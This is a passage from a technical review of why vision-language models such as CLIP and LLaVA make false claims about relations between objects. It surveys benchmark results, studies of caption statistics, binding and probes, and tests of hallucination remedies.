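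A model doesn't need to see every triple if it can learn "under" once and apply it to any two things. People understand "a giraffe under a piano" without having seen one. Missing triples therefore explain errors only if models fail to generalise in this way, and the evidence is mixed. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP's performance on objects it had never seen together could be predicted from how often it had seen each one separately. This suggests that CLIP doesn't need to see every combination, but the study covered only objects because its method couldn't reliably count actions. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) concludes that CLIP essentially memorises each combination of features, such as a colour and a shape, instead of learning a general rule.

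### Things that often occur together

Wu, Ji and colleagues link false relational claims by LLaVA-1.5 to three patterns in MSCOCO captions:

- Some relations often accompany each other. Shown a person holding a hair dryer but not using it, the model answered that the person was drying her hair.
- Some relations often go with a particular first entity. Shown a cat in a football kit with a ball, the model wrongly agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when the question said "cat".
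- Some relations often go with a particular second entity, as "riding" does with "bike".

For one example of each pattern, they also found that the model wrongly accepted the most frequently co-occurring relations more often. This is only a correlation, and common relations may also be the hardest to rule out visually. Tri-HE's finding that relation error rates are lower for frequent pairs of objects is also correlational.

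Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, separated the frequency of a pair from the frequency of each word. They used pointwise mutual information,

pmi(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) reflects how often two words share a caption, and p(a) and p(b) how often each appears at all. The score is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts. If "dog" is in 2% of captions and "bench" in 1%, chance predicts both in 0.02%. If both are actually in 0.1%, the pair is five times as common as expected and the score is log 5.

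Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each contained an object to identify, such as a broom, and something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest scores than on the 5% with the highest. They also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs. Accuracy was about 10 points lower when the pasted object was unlikely to appear with the object in the photograph than when it was likely to.

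These tests cover what an object is, not how it relates to the object it is paired with, so they show that rare pairings make entity claims less accurate too. Rare pairings may matter more for relational claims, which always involve at least two things, but Qu and Xie didn't measure that.

### What captions leave out

On average, an MSCOCO caption has 3.6 object words and 1.3 relation words. About 16% of the 591,753 captions have no relation word, while only 419 have no object word. Wang and colleagues similarly found 4 to 10 times as many nouns as verbs in commonly used training sets.

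These totals don't mean that a typical relation is rarer than a typical object. As Wang and colleagues point out, English has many more nouns than verbs, so the smaller total for verbs is spread over fewer words. R-Bench's questions include 3,028 kinds of object and 739 relations that also appear in MSCOCO captions. If these were the only objects and relations in the captions, each object would appear about 700 times on average and each relation about 1,000 times.

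The relations people leave out may matter more. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) argues that people omit whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would give the cat undue importance and raise the question of whose left is meant. Someone who sees a boy throw a ball won't add that the ball will fall.

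They measured the omission by searching for phrases such as "right of", then checking samples by hand to see whether the image showed the relation. They estimate that 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, state a spatial relation. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions.

The estimate depends on which words count as spatial. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues found spatial relations in 3.7% of MSCOCO captions, while Wu, Ji and colleagues counted about 27 spatial phrases per 100 captions. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million, which would seem enough to learn a few prepositions if training rewarded a model for using them.

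Caption writers supply more of the missing relations when their instructions ask for them. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With MSCOCO's instructions, 8 captions stated a spatial relation and 2 stated a temporal one. When the instructions asked for the positions of objects, up to 21 captions stated a spatial relation. When the instructions also asked for temporal relations, 44 captions stated a temporal relation.

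### Contrastive training

CLIP learns from images and captions by contrastive training, which repeats four steps:

1. The training program draws a batch of N images with their captions.
2. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption.
3. The program calculates the similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j, which gives N × N numbers.
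4. It adjusts both encoders so that each image is more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others.

The error for image i is

L_i = −log [exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T)],

where T controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The error is near zero when the image's own caption scores far above the rest. A second term does the same for each caption.

Suppose one image shows a horse eating grass, and the other captions in the batch describe a bowl of soup, two aeroplanes and a wedding. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch contained another caption with the same words in a different order. If one caption in ten million met that condition, a batch of 30,000 would include one about 0.3% of the time.

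Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, tested how much word order matters for matching images with captions. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, and for 34.1% when the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption. BLIP fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. The researchers call such losses marginal. That understates CLIP's drop of about a third, but both models could find most of the same captions without any grammar. They also cite Tejankar and colleagues (2021), who found that training on unordered sets of words did little harm to a model's ability to classify images.

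This account fits CLIP better than it fits models that write answers. Those models are trained to predict the next word, which depends on word order, though many of them use CLIP's image encoder. Even in CLIP, contrastive training does not necessarily erase information about which attribute belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2026) found this information in each of CLIP's encoders and traced the weakness to how the two encoders match up.

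### The ARO benchmark

Yuksekgonul and colleagues created ARO, short for Attribution, Relation and Order, to test models for this weakness. A model sees part of a Visual Genome photograph and chooses between two captions:

- in the 23,937 relation items, the false caption swaps the two objects, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse";
- in the 28,748 attribute items, it swaps the attributes, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door.

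In a separate test of word order, the model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so random guessing would score 20%. CLIP scored 46% on captions from MSCOCO and 59% on captions from another collection, Flickr30k.

| Model | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 62% |
| BLIP | 59% | 88% |
| X-VLM | 73% | 87% |
| FLAVA | 24% | 73% |
| NegCLIP | 80% | 71% |

Guessing gives 50% in both columns. All four existing models did worse on relations than on attributes, although the difference for CLIP is small.

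To fix this, the researchers trained NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on MSCOCO with hard negatives added to each batch. These were false captions made by swapping words in the true one. They also added images similar to those already in the batch. The model could then no longer find the right caption from words like "horse" and "grass" alone. Accuracy on word order rose to 86% on MSCOCO and 91% on Flickr30k.

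The improvement looks less impressive in the results for individual relations. The middle column shows scores for CLIP fine-tuned on the same captions without hard negatives.

| Relation | Items | CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| on | 1,684 | 52% | 58% | 86% |
| wearing | 949 | 47% | 88% | 99% |
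| in front of | 588 | 54% | 70% | 75% |
| behind | 574 | 56% | 34% | 29% |

Left and right make up almost two thirds of the relation items, and NegCLIP still scores near chance on them. The overall score of 80% doesn't reflect this because it gives each of the 48 relations equal weight. If each item counts equally, NegCLIP scores 55% on the spatial relations and CLIP scores 50%.

NegCLIP does best on relations such as "wearing", where the correct caption can be worked out from the words alone because a shirt can't wear a man. Its score of 29% on "behind" is well below chance, which suggests that it rates one word order higher regardless of the image. This pattern would appear if NegCLIP gave higher scores to captions that name the foreground object first, since that order is right for "in front of" and wrong for "behind".

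### Criticism of ARO and of hard negatives

Programs that never receive the image can solve many of ARO's items, so Hsieh and colleagues created SugarCrepe. They also retested training on hard negatives as a remedy. On false captions made by automatic swapping, training on hard negatives of the same type raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP model from 69% to 94%. On SugarCrepe's more natural swaps, the same training raised it only from 71% to 76%, while people scored 99.5%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to spot signs of automatic editing.

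Training on hard negatives can also make a model reject true captions. Every edited caption in this training is false, so the model can succeed by detecting edits. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), using edits that keep a caption true. For example, if the original caption is "cutting board next to pan", then "cutting board far from pan" is false but "cutting board near pan" is true.

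| Model | Original ranked above the false caption | Original and true rewording both ranked above it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| DAC-LLM, trained on hard negatives | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| CLIP trained on hard negatives and true rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |

These scores average attributes and relations. DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrinks from 26 points to 2 when the model must also accept a true rewording. Adding true rewordings to the training data helps, but people scored 97% on both measures.

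Familiar pairings may also inflate scores. According to *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), 79.8% of the pairings in ARO's true attribute captions also occur in MSCOCO, compared with 41.8% of those in the false ones. A model trained on MSCOCO could therefore score well by choosing the more familiar pairing. In a separate test with artificial data, all nine CLIP models became less accurate as more of the pairings were new to them.

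### What frequency fails to predict

In ARO, CLIP scores 52% for "on", one of the most common relations, and 64% for the much rarer "under", which suggests that frequency is not the main cause of the gap. The contrastive objective could explain these scores, because a word that fits many of the captions in a batch does little to identify the right one.

Left and right are a less clear counterexample. They are the most common relations in ARO, and almost any photograph has something to the left of something else. But captions seldom mention them, so the training data has few examples that connect the words with the arrangement. This fits the explanation that captions omit relations, but not the idea that relations are hard because they are rare in the world.

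Frequency in the training text also does not predict which models do best. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues tested models on photographs of two household objects, with four options ("on", "under", "left of" and "right of"). They also tested whether models could tell if a photograph was taken before or after an event.

| Model | Spatial relations in training text | Spatial accuracy | Temporal relations in training text | Temporal accuracy |
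|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, five sizes | 0.1% | 26–31% | 0.2% | 52–59% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 4.7% | 37.6% | 0.6% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 4.7% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 74.5% |
| Molmo, two 7B versions | 2.2% | 75.5%, 87.6% | 0.3% | 78.0%, 80.5% |

Guessing gives 25% on the spatial test and 50% on the temporal one. CLIP has the least relational text in its training data and the lowest scores, as expected. But Molmo scores higher than LLaVA-1.5, even though the share of relational text in its training data is about half as large. Molmo was also trained on object coordinates, which a word search doesn't count but which may help with positions. The two LLaVA models have the same training data, so something else must explain the larger one's 24-point lead on the spatial test.

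The effect of scale depends on the kind of model. Across 32 CLIP models, more computing power didn't improve spatial accuracy. But on the same test, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%. Their developers haven't published the training data, so outside researchers can't tell whether the higher scores come from better data, a different objective or something else.

In CLIP models, increasing scale can even widen the gap at first. Hsieh and colleagues compared four models from the DataComp project, whose training sets ranged from 13 million to 13 billion examples. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

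| Training examples | Replaced object | Replaced relation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 56.9% | 52.0% | 5 points |
| 128 million | 77.0% | 57.7% | 19 points |
| 1 billion | 92.7% | 63.9% | 29 points |
| 13 billion | 95.5% | 70.0% | 26 points |

The models also differ in size and design, but the pattern suggests that models need far fewer examples to learn objects than to learn relations. The gap narrows only once accuracy on objects has little room left to improve.

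Finally, contrastive training can't explain false relational claims in written text, because language models learn from text without it.

### Experiments that changed the data

Most of the evidence above comes from comparing things that differ in more than frequency. Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence about causes, but most of them concern objects, attributes or counting.

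Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with objects pasted in, including some unlikely pairings. On new photographs of this kind, the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely pairings fell from 10 points to 1. The improvement did not carry over to their generated images, where the link between accuracy and how likely a pairing was remained about as strong as after ordinary fine-tuning.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. The model's counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of examples but only 6.9% involving counting, it rose to 50.7%, so the content of the data mattered as well as the amount. They didn't run this experiment for spatial or temporal relations.

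In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) trained models on artificial data whose properties they could control. Models were worse at matching attributes to objects when captions were incomplete, mentioned few attributes or described only the most noticeable object. Larger batches didn't solve the problem, even though they should contain more hard negatives by chance. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, small models trained from scratch learned a rule that worked for new combinations once the training data included enough other combinations. The training data therefore doesn't need to include every combination, at least for simple artificial scenes.

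The most direct evidence about relations comes from Nie and colleagues, who greatly raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on positions by fine-tuning it. The model could therefore learn much more about positions than its original training had taught it. But the fine-tuning data consisted of questions in the same format as the test, so the result doesn't show that missing relations in ordinary captions caused the original errors. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models from scratch, one on ordinary captions and one on captions that also state the obvious relations. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues write that creating such a dataset was beyond their resources.

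## Do models fail to represent relations, or fail to use what they represent?

Models do both. Models like CLIP can lose information about which object is on which side when they compress the image into a single vector. Models that write answers can often report a relation correctly but fail to use it in a further step. In other cases, a model records the wrong position and then reasons correctly from it.

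### The binding problem

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a green circle, and a model represents it by adding up one vector for each feature. A picture of a green square and a red circle then gets the same representation, because the order of addition doesn't matter:

v(red) + v(square) + v(green) + v(circle) = v(green) + v(square) + v(red) + v(circle).

The sum records which features are present but not which belong together. Keeping track of which features belong together is called binding. Relations need it too, because v(woman) + v(watches) + v(dog) is the sum both for a woman watching a dog and for a dog watching a woman. The idea comes from research on human vision in the early 1980s, summarised in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026). People who see several objects very briefly sometimes combine the colour of one with the shape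 of another, and they avoid these errors by attending to one object at a time.

A model could avoid the problem by having a separate vector for every combination, such as "red square". But six colours and six shapes would then need 36 vectors instead of 12, and learning about red squares would teach the model nothing about red circles. Vision-language models can also avoid the problem because they keep a separate vector for each image patch. One patch's vector can represent "red" and "square", and another's "green" and "circle". The equation therefore applies most directly to models that merge all the patches into one vector.

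### Interference between similar objects

Vision-language models seem to build their representations from shared features. Haputhanthri and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors for 16 combinations of colour and letter shape. The pattern of similarities matched shared features (a correlation of 0.93) better than a separate code for each combination (0.63). With separate codes, a red L would be no more similar to a red T than to a blue H.

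Shared features can cause interference, in which a model confuses objects because their vectors overlap. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They calculated a vector for each kind of coloured shape by averaging each model's vectors for image patches that contained it and subtracting the overall average. They showed the models pictures of 2 to 40 shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart.

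The models did worse when the picture contained another shape whose vector was close to the purple heart's. The correlation between this similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the heart was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. Interference therefore made models both miss objects and report absent ones.

To check that the models use such vectors, the researchers replaced one concept with another in the internal activity:

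h′ = h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b,

where h is the vector for a patch, and a and b are the vectors for the two concepts, scaled to length 1. Replacing "red" with "blue" made Qwen describe a red rose as blue. On 60 photographs, changes of this kind made the models report the new colour 85% to 96% of the time. It was harder to turn one coloured shape into another without affecting the rest of the picture. This worked 78% of the time for Qwen, 75% for Gemma and 36% for InternVL.

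These experiments show that the vectors influence answers, but not that their overlap causes the errors. Savietto and colleagues didn't change how much the vectors overlap, so a purple star could be easy to mistake for a purple heart for other reasons. Their correlations also use averages over groups of trials, which makes them look stronger than they would for single trials. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) looks for interference in single neurons of CLIP. It reports neurons that respond to several features, such as both circles and squares, but only a weak link between this overlap and confusion.

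Haputhanthri and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target among 50 objects, it directed more attention to objects that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. If the problem comes from processing all the objects at once, taking them one at a time should help. They therefore fine-tuned the model to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and compared it with a version fine-tuned to answer directly.

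Both versions almost always found the target when the picture contained only one, as in training. Only the pointing version stayed accurate when there were more targets, although extra targets should make the task easier. Both versions also learned to count up to 10 objects. With 11 to 15 objects, the pointing version still did well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%.

The drop to 0% may have little to do with binding, since a model fine-tuned only on answers up to 10 may never give a higher one. In a more informative control experiment, a version that listed the shapes and colours with dots in place of the coordinates did worse than the pointing version, so the benefit of pointing doesn't come only from writing more text.

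All these tasks involve finding objects, counting them or matching them with colours. None requires judging how two objects are related, so saying that interference also causes false relational claims is an extrapolation.

### Binding by position

Models also have a way to keep features together. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, gave models a picture of several objects and an unfinished caption that mentioned all but one of them. The model had to name the missing object. Its internal activity suggested three steps:

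1. The model finds the position of each object that the caption mentions.
2. It selects the position of the object that the caption leaves out.
3. It uses this position to look up the object's colour and shape.

The internal code for a position is the same whatever object is there, so it can link "red" to "square" without a special vector for red squares.

To test this explanation, Assouel and colleagues used realistic scenes with two coloured animals and replaced the code for one animal's position with the code for the other's. All seven models then gave the wrong animal's colour more than 79% of the time, whichever of the three steps the researchers changed. These figures are for the intervention strength that worked best in each case.

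Position codes were less distinct when objects shared colours and shapes. An earlier version of the study, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), tested whether this causes errors in Qwen2-VL-7B. In pictures whose objects shared many features, the test replaced the codes with average codes from pictures whose objects shared fewer.

| Objects in the picture | Fewer shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, codes replaced |
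|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The change recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so interference and position codes seem to be parts of one explanation. A model uses an object's features to find its position, and this becomes less reliable when other objects share those features.

In one of their experiments, the models had to name the colour of the object directly above, below, left or right of another. Adding the position code of the correct object improved accuracy in all five models that weren't already near-perfect. Since this intervention supplies the object's position, the models could evidently identify the colour but often failed to work out which position the relation referred to.

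In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models attach similar codes to the words for objects. They changed these codes in 11 models, which reversed about 64% of answers about left and right in the median model, compared with about 30% for random changes of the same size.

The codes also help locate the source of errors. When LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 11B answered wrongly, their position codes tended to be wrong too, so the later reasoning was probably not at fault. LLaVA's wrong answers depended less than its correct ones on the part of the photograph that showed the object, which suggests a problem in its vision encoder. Llama showed no such difference, so its errors probably arise when information moves from the image to the words. LLaVA also failed to keep depth separate from height, since changing the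 code for an object's height changed its answers about "in front of" and "behind".

### What a probe can show

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model failed to represent a relation or failed to use it, so researchers often use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as which object is on the left, from a model's internal activity. If it succeeds on new images, the activity contains information about the property or something correlated with it, but the model may not use that information.

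Savietto and colleagues also trained probes to recognise colours and tried to change the colours that models reported by using the probes' vectors. This worked only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma and 61% in InternVL, far less often than with the averaged vectors. A pattern that helps a probe tell colours apart can therefore differ from the one the model uses.

A probe can also succeed by using a related cue. Suppose a mug moves from one side of a table to the other while the table stays in place. A probe could predict "the mug is left of the table" by detecting that something is on the left, without any information about what it is. A probe's failure isn't conclusive either, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't detect.

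Changing a model's internal activity and observing its answer gives better evidence of what the model uses. But large artificial changes can have effects that normal activity doesn't, as Che and Li found when they tested features linked to familiar names.

### Left and right in models like CLIP

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used probes to find out why CLIP-like models are so bad at telling left from right. These models pool an image's patch vectors into a single vector and compare it with the caption's vector. Pooling may lose the relation, or the pooled vector may contain it in a form that caption vectors don't match.

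To isolate information about left and right, they compared the pooled vector z of each image with that of its mirror image:

z⁻ = ½[z(image) − z(mirror image)].

Anything that flipping the image leaves unchanged cancels out in z⁻. On simple photographs of two objects, a probe could read left and right from z⁻ with 77% to 99% accuracy across ten models, while the models' own scores for matching images to captions were at chance. Changing the wording of the captions hardly helped. A search through a million captions found a pair that worked for only one of the ten models, with a median accuracy of 68%. So z⁻ contained the left-right information, but ordinary comparison with a caption didn't use it.

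A second test gave a different result. It used images of two cut-out objects on a plain background, placed side by side or one above the other, in both orders. The pooled vector almost always revealed whether the arrangement was horizontal or vertical, but in nine of the ten models, probes did little better than chance at identifying which object was on which side. More complex classifiers also failed, although they could detect an artificial signal of the same strength. The patch vectors still contained the relation, since a fixed formula applied to them identified the correct arrangement out of four 81% to 99% of the time.

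The binding problem could explain this loss. If pooling roughly adds up objects and positions, a dog on the left and a cat on the right give the same sum as the same animals swapped. But in the photographs only one of the two objects moves, so a sum could still reveal the arrangement. This may be why the probe succeeded there. If so, its success doesn't show that the pooled vector records which object is where. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou leave open why pooling loses the information.

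Pooling may often lose information about relations in everyday photographs. On a set of more cluttered scenes, probes of the pooled vector scored 48% to 54%, while the formula applied to the patches scored 72% to 75%.

### Reporting a relation but not using it

Vision-language models that write answers can use the patch vectors directly, so they don't have to lose relations through pooling. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, tested whether three Qwen3.5 models could use the relations they reported. Each of 47 scenes came with four separate tasks:

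- report how two objects are related, for example that one is behind the other;
- work out the relation after a described change of coordinates, using the image;
- do the same when the prompt also states the original relation correctly;
- do the same when the prompt contains the correct word but marks it as irrelevant.

| Model | Reports the relation | Works out the new relation | With the original relation supplied | With the word marked irrelevant |
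|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 35 of 47 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 9B | 42 of 47 | 11 | 37 | 9 |
| 27B | 41 of 47 | 4 | 47 | 14 |

The 27B model failed to work out the new relation in at least 37 of the 41 scenes where it could report the original one. Yet it carried out the change of coordinates perfectly when it was given the original relation, so it had both of the necessary abilities but rarely combined them. Supplying the relation didn't help the 4B model, which probably had trouble with the change of coordinates itself.

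A score of 4 out of 47 may reflect a systematic mistake, such as giving the original relation instead of the new one. If so, the model used the relation but skipped the next step.

Zhang and Lu's main results are about numbers of objects. The 4B model failed to use 62% of the counts it reported correctly, compared with 50% for the 9B model and 11% for the 27B model. For relations, the table implies shares of at least 66%, 74% and 90%, respectively. Larger models therefore did better with counts but not with relations. However, the two tests involve different changes, and 47 scenes are too few to show that relations are harder to use in general.

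The failure resembles the one in chained questions, where a model knows two facts but can't combine them without writing out the steps. Zhang and Lu tested the models with reasoning switched off. If the 27B model first wrote down its own answer about the original relation, then used that answer as reliably as a supplied one, it would be right in about 41 of the 47 scenes. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-4o with the left-right captions in RocketScience, where it could already locate both objects.

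### What each diagnosis predicts about remedies

The diagnoses predict different remedies:

| Diagnosis | What should help | What should help less |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling loses the relation | Better pooling, or reading the relation from the patches | Rewording the caption |
| The model records a wrong position | A better encoder, or training on positions | Longer reasoning from the same record |
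| The relation is present but unused | Better reading-out, or written reasoning | A better encoder |

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's formula reads the relation from the patches. If xⱼ is the horizontal position of patch j (larger to the right), pⱼ its vector, and t(A) and t(B) the vectors for the names of two objects, the score for "A is left of B" is proportional to

(Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ) · [t(B) − t(A)].

The score is high when the patches that match B are further right than those that match A. The formula needs no training. On a collection of 118,287 photographs, it raised accuracy at choosing the correct arrangement of two objects over the reverse from 51–53% to 81–96%. But it requires a query already split into two objects and a relation. When a program had to extract these from ordinary sentences, average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. The formula also calculates the relation from positions without changing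 the model, so the model does not learn what "left" means.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found no such effect from training on more relational captions. They trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation up to 100%. Accuracy on left and right averaged 50.0% and didn't improve as the share rose. This is close to the experiment that Kamath, Hessel and colleagues lacked the resources to run, though with only 373,528 images. Even when every caption stated a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" stayed almost identical (a cosine of 0.987), because separating them did little to reduce the contrastive training loss. An image vector can therefore contain information that is still hard to connect to words.

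A better encoder didn't solve this problem either. Two models trained to match image patches with text still scored 48% on left and right. Another approach is to give the encoder the question as well as the image. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports that an encoder trained this way began to bind features and locate the relevant object by itself.

Training a small vision-language model on positions has shown some benefit. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on artificial images and rewarded it both for forming the right position codes and for giving the right answers. Accuracy on spatial relations in real photographs rose from 77% to 91%, compared with 85% after the same number of steps without the reward for position codes.

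Zhang and Lu tried to make relations more usable by training Qwen3.5-9B to write out spatial facts, including those that hold after each change to a scene. They then tested it on pairs of one true and one false claim about changed scenes, without asking it to write out the facts. It judged both claims correctly in 68.4% of pairs, compared with 38.7% after training on answers alone. The improvement doesn't prove that the model already represented the relations but didn't use them, because the same training can also improve how well a model reads relations from the image. Both kinds of training also made the model less likely to recognise when the image didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

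## Do methods that reduce false claims about objects also work for relations?

Methods that reduce false claims about objects only sometimes work for relations. Several that help slightly with objects do little or nothing for relations. Training on examples of false relational claims works much better, which suggests that many earlier methods failed because they left relations out rather than because relational claims are hard to improve through training.

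### Object remedies tested on verbs

Wang and colleagues, who created Verb Mirage, applied six existing remedies to LLaVA-1.5. All six had done well on objects. Three of them don't retrain the model:

- OPERA penalises the model for relying too much on a few earlier tokens that summarise the text so far;
- VCD compares the model's word choices for the original image with those for a distorted copy, and favours words that depend on the real image;
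- Nullu edits the model's weights to remove patterns linked to hallucinated answers.

The other three involve training. REVERIE and HaloQuest fine-tune the model on examples designed for the purpose, while Octopus trains it to choose between several methods like VCD. For comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 60,000 examples from Pangea, which combines existing collections of labelled actions.

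| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Yes-or-no accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Multiple choice, object named | Multiple choice, object not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2% | 97% | 71% | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| OPERA | 42.5% | 100% | 86% | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| VCD | 52.4% | 98% | 71% | 54.3% | 48.9% |
| Nullu | 52.0% | 99% | 71% | 56.0% | 53.2% |
| REVERIE | 40.7% | 98% | 88% | 37.9% | 41.3% |
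| Octopus | 52.1% | 98% | 71% | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| HaloQuest | 70.6% | 81% | 35% | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| Pangea | 78.5% | 69% | 17% | 61.7% | 60.8% |

The columns on true and false claims are estimates from each version's accuracy and F1 score on questions that name the object. With five of the six remedies, the model accepted the same share of false claims as before or a larger one. HaloQuest halved that share, even though its training examples contain little about verbs. But the model also did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions, so HaloQuest probably made it less likely to answer "yes" without making it better at recognising actions.

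After training on Pangea, the model accepted far fewer false claims and did better on multiple-choice questions. However, it also rejected almost a third of the true claims, and some of the training examples may resemble those in the test.

VCD often had no effect. In another model, Qwen-VL, it left the probabilities of the possible answers unchanged in about 18,600 of 20,000 cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on language habits to judge verbs, and that VCD can't easily remove these habits.

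A remedy's weak transfer to relations is less surprising if it also does little for objects. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Its effect on action relations was inconsistent. Across five models and five sets of questions, VCD raised accuracy in 14 of the 25 comparisons and lowered it in 11, with changes ranging from −7 to +8 points.

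### Models tuned against hallucination

Xiao and colleagues tested several models that other researchers had tuned to hallucinate less. These are the models' scores on FINER-CompreCap's pairs of true and false questions, where guessing gives 4%.

| Tuned model | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRV-Instruct-V2 | 6.1% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 11.4% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| RLHF-V | 13.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
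| OPA-DPO | 10.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| RLAIF-V | 62.2% | 39.6% | 19.2% |

These scores are weak evidence that the tuning failed on relations. Xiao and colleagues didn't report how the models scored before tuning, and the models started from different models and were trained on different data. Most build on older models that may have already been bad at such detailed questions. RLHF-V scores only 13.4% even on objects, so its 1.6% on relations isn't evidence of a problem specific to relations. Scores below chance suggest that some models often answer "yes" to both questions in a pair, or "no" to both.

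A better test compares a tuned model with the same model before tuning. Xiao and colleagues did this for RLAIF-V, which builds on a model called OmniLMM and learns from another model's judgements of its answers. On AMBER, a test of yes-or-no questions, tuning raised accuracy by 0.5 points on whether objects exist and by 5.0 points on relations, but lowered it by 4.0 points on attributes. On CRPE, another test of relations, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. General tuning can therefore improve accuracy on relations more than on objects, at least on one test.

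### Directing attention to the right part of the image

Some remedies change how much of a model's attention goes to the image as it generates text. Qin and colleagues found that image patches made up 88% of LLaVA-1.5's input but received 4% to 16% of the model's attention in all but the first two layers. They consider this low attention the main cause of false claims about actions.

Simply increasing attention to the whole image doesn't solve the problem, though. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gradually increased this attention in LLaVA-1.5. The model's F1 score on POPE rose steadily by 3.1 points, but its score on the relation test Reefknot rose slightly and then fell back to about where it started. Wang and colleagues similarly found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to pay more attention to the image when it accepted a false claim about a verb.

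Qin and colleagues' method, relation-aware visual enhancement, instead directs attention to the patches that matter for an action:

1. GPT-5 writes pairs of questions about the same image that differ only in the verb, such as "hold" and "ride", and people check them.
2. The researchers measure how much each attention head changes its focus when the verb changes. If A and Â are its attention to the image patches for the two questions, its sensitivity is ‖A − Â‖ divided by the average of ‖A‖ and ‖Â‖.
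3. When the model answers a new question, the method finds the patches that the five most sensitive heads in a layer focus on. It leaves out those that the five least sensitive heads also focus on, since these are often background.
4. It increases the attention that all heads in the layer pay to the remaining patches.

The method needs no training and adds little computing time. It raised accuracy on action relations for all five models and on all five sets of questions. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show that higher accuracy doesn't always mean fewer false claims. The last two columns are shares of all questions, estimated from accuracy and F1.

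| Test | Accuracy | True claims correctly accepted | False claims correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel, photographs | 71.1% → 78.1% | 49% → 47% | 22% → 31% |
| MMRel, generated images | 69.1% → 71.6% | 42% → 43% | 27% → 29% |
| R-Bench, whole image | 78.1% → 79.1% | 64% → 62% | 14% → 17% |
| R-Bench, marked objects | 62.9% → 74.5% | 51% → 72% | 12% → 2% |
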